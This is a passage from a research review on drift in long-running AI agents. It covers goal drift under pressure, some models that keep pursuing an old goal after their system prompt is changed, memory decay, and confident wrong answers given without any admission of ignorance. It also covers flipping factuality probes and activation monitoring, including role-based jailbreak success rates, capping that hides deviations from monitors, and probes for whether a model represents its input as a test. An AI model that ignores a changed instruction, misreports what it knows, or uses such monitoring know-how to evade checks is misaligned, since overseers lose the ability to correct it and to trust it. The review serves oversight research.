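The study also tested whether long contexts cause the decline. In one version, the agent received the same operations over the same number of turns, but the harness carried forward only a short state and recent history. The decline was steeper in this version. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 0.50, compared with about 0.64 with the full history. Putting all the operations into a single prompt gave a lower starting level but about the same decline as the full history. For these tasks, then, the number of dependent operations mattered more than the length of the context. A summary written by a capable model might keep more of what the agent needs than the harness's fixed procedure did.

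The paper's projections for production are less trustworthy. It starts from an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100, but a constant reliability of 0.61 would give 2% for 8 steps and practically zero for 100.

### Holding on to a goal

An agent can also do its work competently but for the wrong purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent traded quarter by quarter while receiving news articles and emails from stakeholders that favoured profit. None of these messages contained a direct order to change its goal.

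Their main score compares a run without pressure to a run with it. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-consistent stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. They separately scored any failure to sell stocks that no longer suited the goal. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, all four models drifted within 30 steps, with scores between 0.25 and 0.93. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal, reduced drift in every case.

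In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, and its only lapses were small failures to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Arike and colleagues found that their environment was too easy to reveal differences between strong models and advised against using it to compare future models.

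Arike and colleagues also tested whether the agents drifted because the original instruction was far back in the context. They replaced the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. Agents seem to imitate the behaviour they see in their own history, as the shuffled transcripts in ContextEcho also suggest. Most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call it suggestive.

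Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They used a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that do not. If the agent invests everything, the score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Uninvested cash counts half as much as money in the wrong stocks.

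Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had other models continue its run for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and mostly made it worse. Versions that reason before they act resisted better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning often appeared to identify the right goal and failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. After a longer run that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

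These models had passed the ordinary test, so their steadiness depended on a clean history. That matters whenever agents hand work to one another or a deployer replaces the model behind a running agent, because the successor reads its predecessor's transcript and may continue the behaviour it finds there.

Menon and colleagues also had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. A deployer who edits an agent's system prompt during a long run should therefore check that the agent follows the new instructions.

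It is uncertain how much of this carries over to other tasks. The researchers built a second environment in which an agent orders a hospital's emergency queue by insurance status, under pressure to put the sickest patients first. Most models recovered from inherited drift there, and only Qwen3-235B retained a notable amount in the version without a change of goal. The queue allows fewer actions than the trading simulation, which may make recovery easier. Each setting used only 5 or 10 random seeds, and the agent always had to choose between two clearly opposed goals.

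### What memory loses between sessions

Within one run, an agent can still see at least part of its history. Across sessions, it depends on what its memory system kept. Zhu and colleagues built the benchmark AgingBench to measure how this memory changes over time. They write each memory update as $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$, where $M_t$ is the old memory, $H_t$ is the latest session, and $\theta$ is the settings of the memory system, including the model that writes the memory, its prompts and any limit on length. Even if $\theta$ never changes, the memory can get worse, because each update works on the output of the one before it.

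They distinguish four ways this can happen. Compression loses information when the system condenses or rewrites what it has stored. Interference occurs when the right fact is still in the store but similar entries, such as another client's budget, crowd it out. Revision problems arise when a fact has changed but the agent uses the old value. Maintenance covers losses caused by operations on the agent itself, such as replacing the model that manages its memory.

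The main experiments simulate 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all, for six kinds of assistant, including one that keeps a project manager's record of decisions and one that serves as a personal planner. A generator plants facts, later changes to those facts, and similar distractors in the dialogues. At ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50, the agent answers test questions without altering its memory, and a fixed rule compares each answer with the answer key.

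Each mechanism has its own loss, with zero as the ideal. Compression loss is the share of facts missing from memory at the end. Interference loss is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still there. Revision loss is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one. To measure maintenance, the researchers replaced the memory-writing model at session 30 and compared the number of stored facts that survived with the number in a paired run that kept the old model.

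The table shows some of the results. Plain retrieval stores the raw dialogue and searches it for passages that resemble the question. A consolidating memory is one the model keeps rewriting. With self-managed notes, the model decides what to write down. SimpleMem has a model turn the dialogue into separate entries and later retrieves them.

| Memory system | Model | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
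|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | GPT-6 Luna | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Consolidating | GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| SimpleMem | GPT-6 Luna | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed notes | GPT-6 Luna | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Self-managed notes | GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Self-managed notes | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

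None of the ten systems had the lowest loss on all four measures with any of the models. Plain retrieval never loses a fact because it deletes nothing, but it keeps every outdated version and often returns the wrong one. The consolidating memory rarely gives an outdated value, but it had lost 97% of the facts that never changed. Its good revision score is also partly an artefact, since the measure counts only answers that name another version, and a memory that has lost the item can't give one.

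Although no system wins, the results differ widely. With Claude Haiku 5.5, self-managed notes lost at most 4% on any measure, but with GPT-4o mini the same system lost three quarters of the facts. The choice of model matters most when the model writes the memory itself. In plain retrieval, the model only reads the passages that the search returns, so a better model helps much less.

A better model can also damage a memory it takes over. When Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 as the writer of a consolidating memory, the share of stored facts that survived to the last session was 64 percentage points lower than without the replacement, because Haiku 5.5's rewrites discarded facts that Haiku 4.5 had been preserving. The negative value for GPT-4o mini in the table means that the new model kept more facts in that case. An upgrade can therefore change an agent's behaviour through its memory as well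 as through the quality of its answers.

The timelines are artificial and designed to strain memory. At 122,000 tokens, the history would fit into the context of many current models, and a strong model that reads all of it answers nearly all the ordinary questions. Some questions, such as how often a value has changed, remain hard even then because the agent has to reconstruct the answer from every update.

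### Why a well-formed answer can hide a lost fact

Suppose a project manager's assistant records one project's budget in session 3. By session 40, its memory also holds the budgets of a dozen other projects. When asked about the first project, the assistant retrieves the five most similar passages from memory, all of which now concern other projects. The model receives several plausible figures and no sign that the right one is missing, so it picks one and replies as confidently as before.

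Zhu and colleagues found this pattern with plain retrieval. As similar entries accumulated, accuracy fell, but the model rarely said that it did not know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to something else. Their prompt asked only for the value, which discourages a model from admitting ignorance, so deployed agents might admit it more often.

Accuracy fell when the question was hidden inside a task, in every system and scenario tested this way. To draft an email to "my gym", for example, the agent must notice that it needs the gym's name and then search for it. Most of the failed replies still looked complete. The agent left a placeholder, omitted the detail or inserted a similar but wrong one, and asked the user in only a minority of cases.

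For a deployer, this means that checks on the form of an answer will miss the failure, and so will a count of refusals or error messages. Finding it requires questions whose answers the deployer already knows. Even then, a wrong answer does not reveal which part of the system failed. Zhu and colleagues locate the fault by repeating the test with parts of the memory system replaced by ideal versions. Let $A_1$ be the agent's normal accuracy, $A_2$ its accuracy when a perfect search delivers the relevant entries from its own store, and $A_3$ its accuracy when it receives the relevant passages of the original dialogue. Then

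$$\text{search error} = A_2 - A_1,\qquad \text{writing error} = A_3 - A_2,\qquad \text{use error} = 1 - A_3.$$

If the three accuracies were 50%, 80% and 95%, search would account for 30 points of the loss, writing for 15 and the model's use of the evidence for 5. Better summaries would help little, because the store already contains most of the answers. The researchers treat these differences as a sign of the likely fault, not an exact breakdown of causes.

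### Why undoing a change may not restore the old behaviour

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that when an agent has drifted because someone edited its instructions, restoring the old text can fail to reverse the drift. Tallam divides a persistent agent into five layers: pretraining, later training for safety and helpfulness, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights while it runs. The self-description is easy to read and restore. Memory is harder to interpret and undo, and changes to weights are harder still.

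The layers also affect each other. A new self-description changes what the agent does, which changes what it stores, and the stored notes go on shaping its behaviour after someone has restored the original description. Tallam calls this a ratchet. The later the correction comes, the more has passed into memory. Tallam's formula for how hard a layer is to govern multiplies its rate of change by its influence on other layers and by how hard it is to reverse, then divides by how visible it is. Memory scores 0.61 and the self-description 0.02, but the inputs are Tallam's illustrative values, not measurements.

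The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini with a description that encouraged careful answers and acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, then had the agent build up a memory from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the careful description and kept the memory. Another model judged how strongly the answers to five difficult work decisions, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice, showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

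$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

Restoring the visible text did not restore the behaviour, but the edit may not have caused the remaining change. The memory came from users who asked for speed, so an agent that kept the careful description throughout might also have become more decisive after the same conversations. The experiment did not test this, and it covers only one model, five tasks and one judge.

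Tallam followed it with a pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which measured how far answers moved from the originals in wording and meaning, without using a judge. After restoration, the answers were still about 80% as far from the originals in meaning as they had been with both the edit and the memory. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that the agent had not written, so the restored agent received nothing that the edit had produced. The pilot shows only that 50 unrelated notes can change an agent's answers. Tallam acknowledges that the design cannot separate a lasting effect of the edit from a general effect of added context. The pilot also did not measure how much two ordinary answers to the same prompt differ, so some of the distance may be random variation.

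The practical advice still holds despite these weaknesses. A deployer who wants to reverse a bad instruction should also restore the memory from before the edit, which is possible only if the harness has kept a copy.

### Two figures that come from a simulation

Rath's *Agent Drift* simulated 847 workflows in multi-agent systems over 3 to 18 months of simulated time, with assumed behaviour for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Articles on agent drift often repeat two of its results, that drift lowers task success by 42% and that it begins after a median of 73 interactions. Both figures describe the simulation, not observed deployments.

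Workflows that scored high on Rath's stability index had a success rate of 87.3%, compared with 50.6% for those that scored low. The 42% is the relative difference between these rates, which are 36.7 percentage points apart. The index includes measures of errors and human intervention, so the lower success rate in the low-scoring group partly follows from how the index is defined. The figure of 73 interactions is the median point at which the index first fell below 0.85, a threshold that Rath chose. The reported reductions in drift from the remedies, up to 81.5%, come from the same simulation. A deployer who schedules a reset every 70 interactions on this basis is relying on the assumptions in Rath's model.

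## What happens to a model's internal representations during a long run?

Since the weights stayed fixed, the changes in tone, accuracy and purpose described so far must have come about through shifts in the model's activations as its context grew or changed. In January 2026, two groups published studies that tracked such shifts directly. Before a conversation began, both groups fixed a direction in activation space that corresponded to some property, then measured the model's position along it at each turn.

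### Fitting a direction for factual answers

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied whether a model's internal separation of true and false answers persists through a conversation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. They began with general yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it read the answer. They therefore had representations of both the right and the wrong answer, regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

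They then trained a linear probe, in this case a logistic regression, to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its vector of weights is the "factuality" direction. Write $\phi(q,a)$ for the probe's score when the model reads answer $a$ to question $q$. To summarise how well the direction separates a set of questions $Q$, they computed a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

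Here $a_i^+$ is the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −3, the question adds 6 to the margin. If a conversation moves those scores to −1 and 2, the same question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual overall than the right ones.

The first test was a short script in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. Two exchanges with reversed answers follow, including one that places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin on general questions shrank after the announcement and was negative after the two exchanges. The accuracy of the model's own answers to these questions also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction that the group had fitted to ethical questions flipped as well.

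An obvious explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer expected in the conversation, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and refitted the probe, so that its direction had to mark the true answer whether or not the model was prompted to reverse its answers. They used this more robust direction in their later experiments.

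### Replayed conversations

The group replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the model's side of them. In one, published by earlier researchers, a user questions a model about its consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At several points the researchers added general questions and questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

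The margin for general questions stayed roughly where it was. For questions on the topic it became negative in both conversations. Gemma's accuracy shows the same split:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

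The answer key for the consciousness questions counts a model's denial of experience as factual, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions have less ambiguous answers, and the reversal was complete on those.

The flip appeared in every layer from about a third of the way through the model onward, where factual and non-factual answers first become separable. It also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying another model's words. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version flipped somewhat less, and the 4-billion version hardly changed. Larger models may be more prone to the flip, or smaller models may follow a long context less well. Qwen3 14B, from the only other model family in the study, reproduced only the opposite-day result. It could not be used to test the longer conversations because it answered the consciousness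 questions at chance level even with no conversation before them.

### Why the framing of the text matters

The effect was faster in a script where two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth as the model argued each side in turn.

Both stories shifted the factuality margin far less than the conversations did. The margin barely moved when a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved more for a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing more than the subject matter it has read. The comparison covers only two stories and a few conversations, which differ in more than their framing, so it supports this interpretation but doesn't establish it.

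If the interpretation is right, persistent agents are exposed to the stronger effect, because their context consists largely of their own past actions and is not labelled as fiction. The interpretation would also fit Arike and colleagues' finding that agents seem to imitate their own history.

A change of role can also partly reverse the shift in representations. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions recovered substantially but did not become positive. The margin on general facts unexpectedly fell, although accuracy on those questions was still 94.8%. A deployer watching only the probe would have seen a decline in factuality that did not appear in the answers.

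The group also tested steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. They used a separate direction, fitted at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is yes. With no prior conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer yes to the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer no. For the consciousness questions, steering had the same effect before and after the conversation. A correction that a deployer has tested in one long context may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

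### The Assistant Axis

Providers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant, but the same models can play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default assistant character. They used the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers drew up 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and consultant, with five system prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response played the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They averaged the activations over all tokens of the remaining responses, usually at the middle layer, to get one vector per role. They got a vector for the default Assistant from responses to the same questions with neutral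 instructions or none.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the second end. This suggested a simpler definition:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

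The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles that the model played fully. A response's position on the axis is the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$, where $h$ is the response's activation and $v$ is the axis scaled to length one. Higher values are closer to the default.

Steering showed that the axis influences behaviour. When the researchers asked Qwen to act as a debugger, it still introduced itself as Qwen. When they also pushed its activations away from the Assistant end of the axis, it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter with more than ten years of experience. Pushing towards the Assistant end made models less likely to comply with harmful requests framed as role-play.

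Lu and colleagues next followed the projection through conversations in which three frontier models played the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. In coding and writing, the model drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's range. In therapy and philosophy, it moved well towards the other end. The pattern held for all three models tested, whichever frontier model played the user. The number of turns therefore cannot explain the drift, because coding and therapy conversations of equal length ended in different places.

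### Accumulated drift or a response to the latest message?

To find what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues predicted each response's position from an embedding of the preceding user message, a vector that captures the message's meaning. With about 15,000 messages per model, the embedding explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. Responses tended to be near the Assistant end after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and far from it after emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

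These figures tell against one simple picture of drift, in which every message pushes the model a certain distance from wherever it was. Write $p_t$ for the position at turn $t$ and $m_t$ for the user's message. In that picture,

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + g(m_t) + \text{noise},$$

so the message should predict the change well, and it does not. Suppose instead that the position responds directly to the message:

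$$p_t = f(m_t) + \text{noise}.$$

The change is then $f(m_t) - f(m_{t-1})$ plus noise, and the latest message determines only the first term. If messages explain 65% of the variance in position and the values of $f$ for successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the latest message alone would explain about 12% of the variance in the change, close to the observed 10%.

The regression still cannot show that history is irrelevant. It appears to pool all four domains, and an embedding easily distinguishes a coding request from an emotional disclosure. Even if the whole conversation determined the position, the latest message would still predict it, because the message indicates the kind of conversation. Lu and colleagues point out that each message also depends on what came before. Separating the effect of the latest message from that of the history would require a test that keeps the last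 message the same while varying the history.

Lampinen and colleagues asked identical questions after different conversation histories. The answers and the margins differed, so history matters, at least when it concerns the same topic as the question. The debate script and the added self-criticism show that recent turns can quickly outweigh older ones. A case study in *The Assistant Axis* suggests the same. A user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, which moved the model far from its default. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back over several turns. By the end, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests.

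Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how quickly a plan loses its influence on an agent's activations. Llama 3.1 70B worked on tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household, and wrote a plan early in each run. The researchers then replayed the same actions and observations without the plan exchange and compared the activations in the two versions just before each action. The difference, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

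Part of this decline is probably an artefact, because the agent's later reasoning restated parts of the plan and that text was present in both versions. In Qwen3 32B, which writes out long reasoning, the difference grew over the run to about 0.13, though the researchers tested it on only 15 tasks. Agents may also still need old text after its influence fades. In a separate test, agents with their full history completed 56.7% of runs, while those that kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages completed 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well did not help, with 20.7% of runs completed.

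The evidence suggests that the latest input has a large immediate effect on a model's internal representations, while older context affects how the model interprets that input. The relative influence of the two after thousands of steps is unknown, and it affects how a deployer should interpret a monitor's output.

If readings mostly reflect the current input, a low value is evidence about the current response but a poor guide to the next one. The monitor then has to take a reading every turn, because a daily check would miss most deviations. The average reading will also change with the mix of tasks, so the deployer has to set a normal range for each kind of request. Restarting the agent would help little, since the next similar message would produce the same reading.

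If readings mostly reflect accumulated context, occasional checks are enough, a steady trend is meaningful, and clearing or repairing the context should help. Snapshot tests can show whether this is so, because the questions stay the same and any change in the readings must come from the history.

### From position to harm, and capping

A model can move away from its default character without doing harm. Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether such movement is linked to harmful responses. In the first turn, the model received one of 275 role prompts and one of ten harmless questions, and the researchers recorded its position on the axis. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful requests. Distance from the Assistant end correlated with more harmful responses, at 0.39 to 0.52 across the models.

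Squaring those correlations shows that position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harm. Much of the rest depended on which character the model had taken on. Prompts for an angel and a demon moved the model about equally far from the default, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. In this experiment, a high projection was therefore good evidence of safety, but a low one was only a reason to look more closely. Both turns were in the same short conversation, so the experiment did not test whether position predicts harm many steps later.

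The same group tried to prevent drift with what they call activation capping. At each chosen layer they replaced the activation $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest projection the method allows. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and the projection is 7. The minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes only activations whose projection is below $\tau$.

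The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections from their role experiments, which was about the average for the default Assistant. They capped eight middle-to-late layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. Role-based jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, and capping reduced harmful responses to them by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same prompts and tests, so the reduction on new prompts may well be smaller.

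In replays of long conversations, the capped models also stopped endorsing one user's delusions and encouraging another's isolation. But capping complicates monitoring, because a capped layer's projection can never fall below $\tau$, so a monitor that reads the activation afterwards will always show it as healthy. A deployer who uses both should record how large a correction the cap made.

### When the direction changes its meaning

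A monitor that uses a fixed direction depends on an assumption of its own. Let $s_t$ be the score at step $t$ and $y$ the property that the deployer cares about, such as whether a statement is false. An alarm threshold set on day one remains valid only if

$$P_t(y \mid s) = P_{t+k}(y \mid s),$$

that is, only if a given score implies the same chance of the property later as it did at the start. This is a stationarity condition on the measuring instrument, and the factuality experiments show it failing. The weights of the probe never changed, yet after the chakras conversation a high score marked the wrong answers about chakras.

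The direction may have stopped representing factuality in that context, or it may always have represented something closer to what the model's current character would assert, and the character changed. Behaviour reversed along with the probe, which fits both explanations. In either case, a deployer's "lie detector" that looks for statements the model represents as false would have missed false statements about chakras, because by then the model represented them as true.

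Deployers can guard against this by regularly testing the probe on questions with known answers. The probe would have passed a test on general science facts throughout both conversations, even while its readings on the topic under discussion were reversed. A coding agent's probe therefore needs control questions about the agent's repository and past decisions, which the deployer has to write and keep up to date.

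In the consciousness conversation, the scores of both right and wrong answers moved somewhat towards "non-factual". This common shift does not affect the margin score or the AUC, but it would make an alarm with a fixed threshold go off more often.

Directions found by other methods can also become unreliable during a long conversation. Contrast-consistent search uses no labelled answers and looks for a direction that gives consistent readings on a statement and its negation. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of general facts correctly with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, the directions from those runs often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

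A probe's direction depends on the prompts used to build it, even before any drift begins. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes that detect whether a model represents its input as a test. These probes are usually built by subtracting the model's average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use from those on prompts that announce a test. In ten small open models, Noël varied only the wording around identical task text. Two directions built with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 even though each used different tasks, compared with 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees) for directions built with different wordings.

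Noël was concerned with comparisons between models, so a deployer who follows one agent with one unchanged probe avoids part of the problem. But two reasonable probes for the same trait could still disagree on whether the agent has drifted. Noël found that adding more wordings made the scores much more reliable, while adding more test items barely helped. Some researchers now make weaker claims about such directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026), for instance, uses a direction similar to the Assistant Axis only to measure shifts, and does not treat it as the unique direction of the Assistant's character.

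Input length can also affect probe readings. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that a model's last-layer activations become sparser, with more values near zero, as the input gets longer, while the middle layers stay relatively stable. This is a reason to prefer middle layers for probes used on long contexts. However, probing the middle layers does not avoid the reversals in the factuality experiments, which occurred in both middle and later layers.

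### From short conversations to tool-using runs

The factuality and Assistant Axis experiments used conversations of at most tens of turns, on open models much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Lu and colleagues also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Neither they nor Lampinen and colleagues included tools, external memory or compaction in their conversations. Applying the results to an agent that has been running for ninety days is therefore an extrapolation.

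*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) examined open models on tool-using tasks in research, coding and table processing. Cui and Luo disabled one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. In the first turn the effects were mostly limited to nearby layers, but by the fourth they reached across nearly the whole depth of the model. In later turns, more layer updates also pointed against the existing activation, which Cui and Luo interpret as correction of earlier features.

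If a layer's role changes in later turns, a probe fitted to that layer on short prompts may then be reading a different stage of the computation. But the measure of dependence takes the largest effect over all positions in the text, so some of its growth could come simply from longer texts having more positions. The trajectories were also only four or five turns long.

Stored notes can also change activations during a long run. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Llama 3.3 70B at the token where it fills in a critical value in a tool call. Subtracting the activation without stored memories from the activation with them isolates what the memories contribute. A deployer of an open model could use the same subtraction to see whether an agent's notes, rather than the current task, are changing an activation reading.

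Ding and colleagues applied the Assistant Axis to a real coding session. They gave Qwen 3 32B about 3,000 tokens of the session and found that its position on the axis differed from its position with no history. They then steered it back by adding the missing amount at one layer, in increasing doses. This restored the projection as intended, but the judge's score for assistant-like answers fell by 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 3.

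One possible reason is that they steered at a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues found that capping needed several layers at once to have a useful effect. Another is that the axis, which was built from role-play, does not capture what changes when a model has been reading code and tool output. In either case, a deployer could have returned the dashboard reading to normal without restoring the agent's behaviour.

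## How can a change in representations be measured and turned into an alarm?

An activation reading is evidence of change only when a deployer compares it with an earlier one. What the deployer can conclude from the comparison depends on what stayed the same between the two readings.

### What to hold fixed

$h_t(q; C)$ denotes the vector that a chosen layer computes at time $t$ when the model reads question $q$ after context $C$. The simplest test is to ask the model a fixed list of questions in an empty context every day and compare $h_t(q; \varnothing)$ with $h_0(q; \varnothing)$. Frozen weights give the same activations every time, apart from numerical noise in serving, so a difference larger than this noise means the provider has changed the weights or the way it serves them. This test cannot detect any effect of the agent's history, because the context is empty.

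*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applied this idea to commercial services, which rarely expose activations, so the study tracked the log probability of a single output token. It queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and compared each window of 24 readings with the previous 24. It flagged a change only if the difference was large both in absolute terms and relative to the endpoint's usual variation. This produced 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Only the providers could confirm them. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

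*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the same problem as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the parameters have not changed. A customer who rejects it learns that something has changed, but not what. The paper lists further training, lower-precision weights and a new system prompt among the possible causes.

A snapshot test appends the same questions to $C_t$, the agent's current context. The difference $h_t(q; C_t) - h_t(q; \varnothing)$ is the effect of everything in that context. Some of this effect comes from the context's length alone, so the test needs a filler control like that of Ding and colleagues. If the snapshot readings change and the empty-context readings do not, the accumulated context is responsible.

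The deployer can also read activations while the agent works. This requires no extra questions and covers the inputs that matter, but the tasks, the context and the serving setup can all change at once, making it hard to tell what caused a change in the readings. Choosing carefully which activations to read removes some of this ambiguity. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitoring method for models that choose between listed options, averages the last layer's activations only over the text that describes the situation, so rewriting the options doesn't change the reading.

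*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends that monitoring start from the observable record of prompts, responses and feedback, with internal readings as an optional refinement. Internal readings are specific to one model, and a deployer who rents the model may have no access to them. The measures below therefore suit model providers and those deployers who run open models.

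### Readings along a direction, and distance from a baseline

The measure that needs the least compute is the projection $\langle h, v \rangle$ of the activation $h$ on a unit reference direction $v$, such as the Assistant Axis. If the activation moves by $\Delta$, the projection changes by $\langle \Delta, v\rangle$, so it misses any movement at right angles to $v$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1.6% of its length along any given $v$, so the projection misses most of it.

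Results can be fairly robust to the choice of direction. When Lu and colleagues replaced the Assistant Axis with the first principal component of their role vectors, therapy and philosophy conversations still drifted the most, and coding conversations stayed stable. Some writing conversations began with a low projection and moved back towards the Assistant end, so a low first reading does not always signal the start of a decline.

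A linear probe's score, $s = w \cdot h + c$, does not change when the representation $h$ moves perpendicular to $w$, and the meaning of the direction $w$ can change during a long conversation. Many probes convert the score into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. This probability is a poor quantity to monitor because it barely changes when the score is very high or very low. For example, a fall in $s$ from 8 to 5 lowers it only from 99.97% to 99.3%.

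A broader measure ignores named traits and asks how unusual an activation is. Suppose the deployer collects activations from a healthy period and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures change in standard deviations, so a shift of a given size counts for more along a direction in which activations vary little. Computing it requires inverting the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is impossible with fewer samples than dimensions. *TrajGuard* (2026), which uses this distance to detect jailbreaks, therefore reduces the activations to their main principal components and then regularises the covariance estimate. The reduction hides any change confined to the discarded components. SHIFT-JEV avoids the covariance matrix by measuring the distance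 to the nearest examples in a reference pool.

A large distance means only that the input or the state is unfamiliar. A new kind of legitimate task can produce a large distance, and a harmful change won't produce one if it stays within the usual range.

### Comparing the whole arrangement

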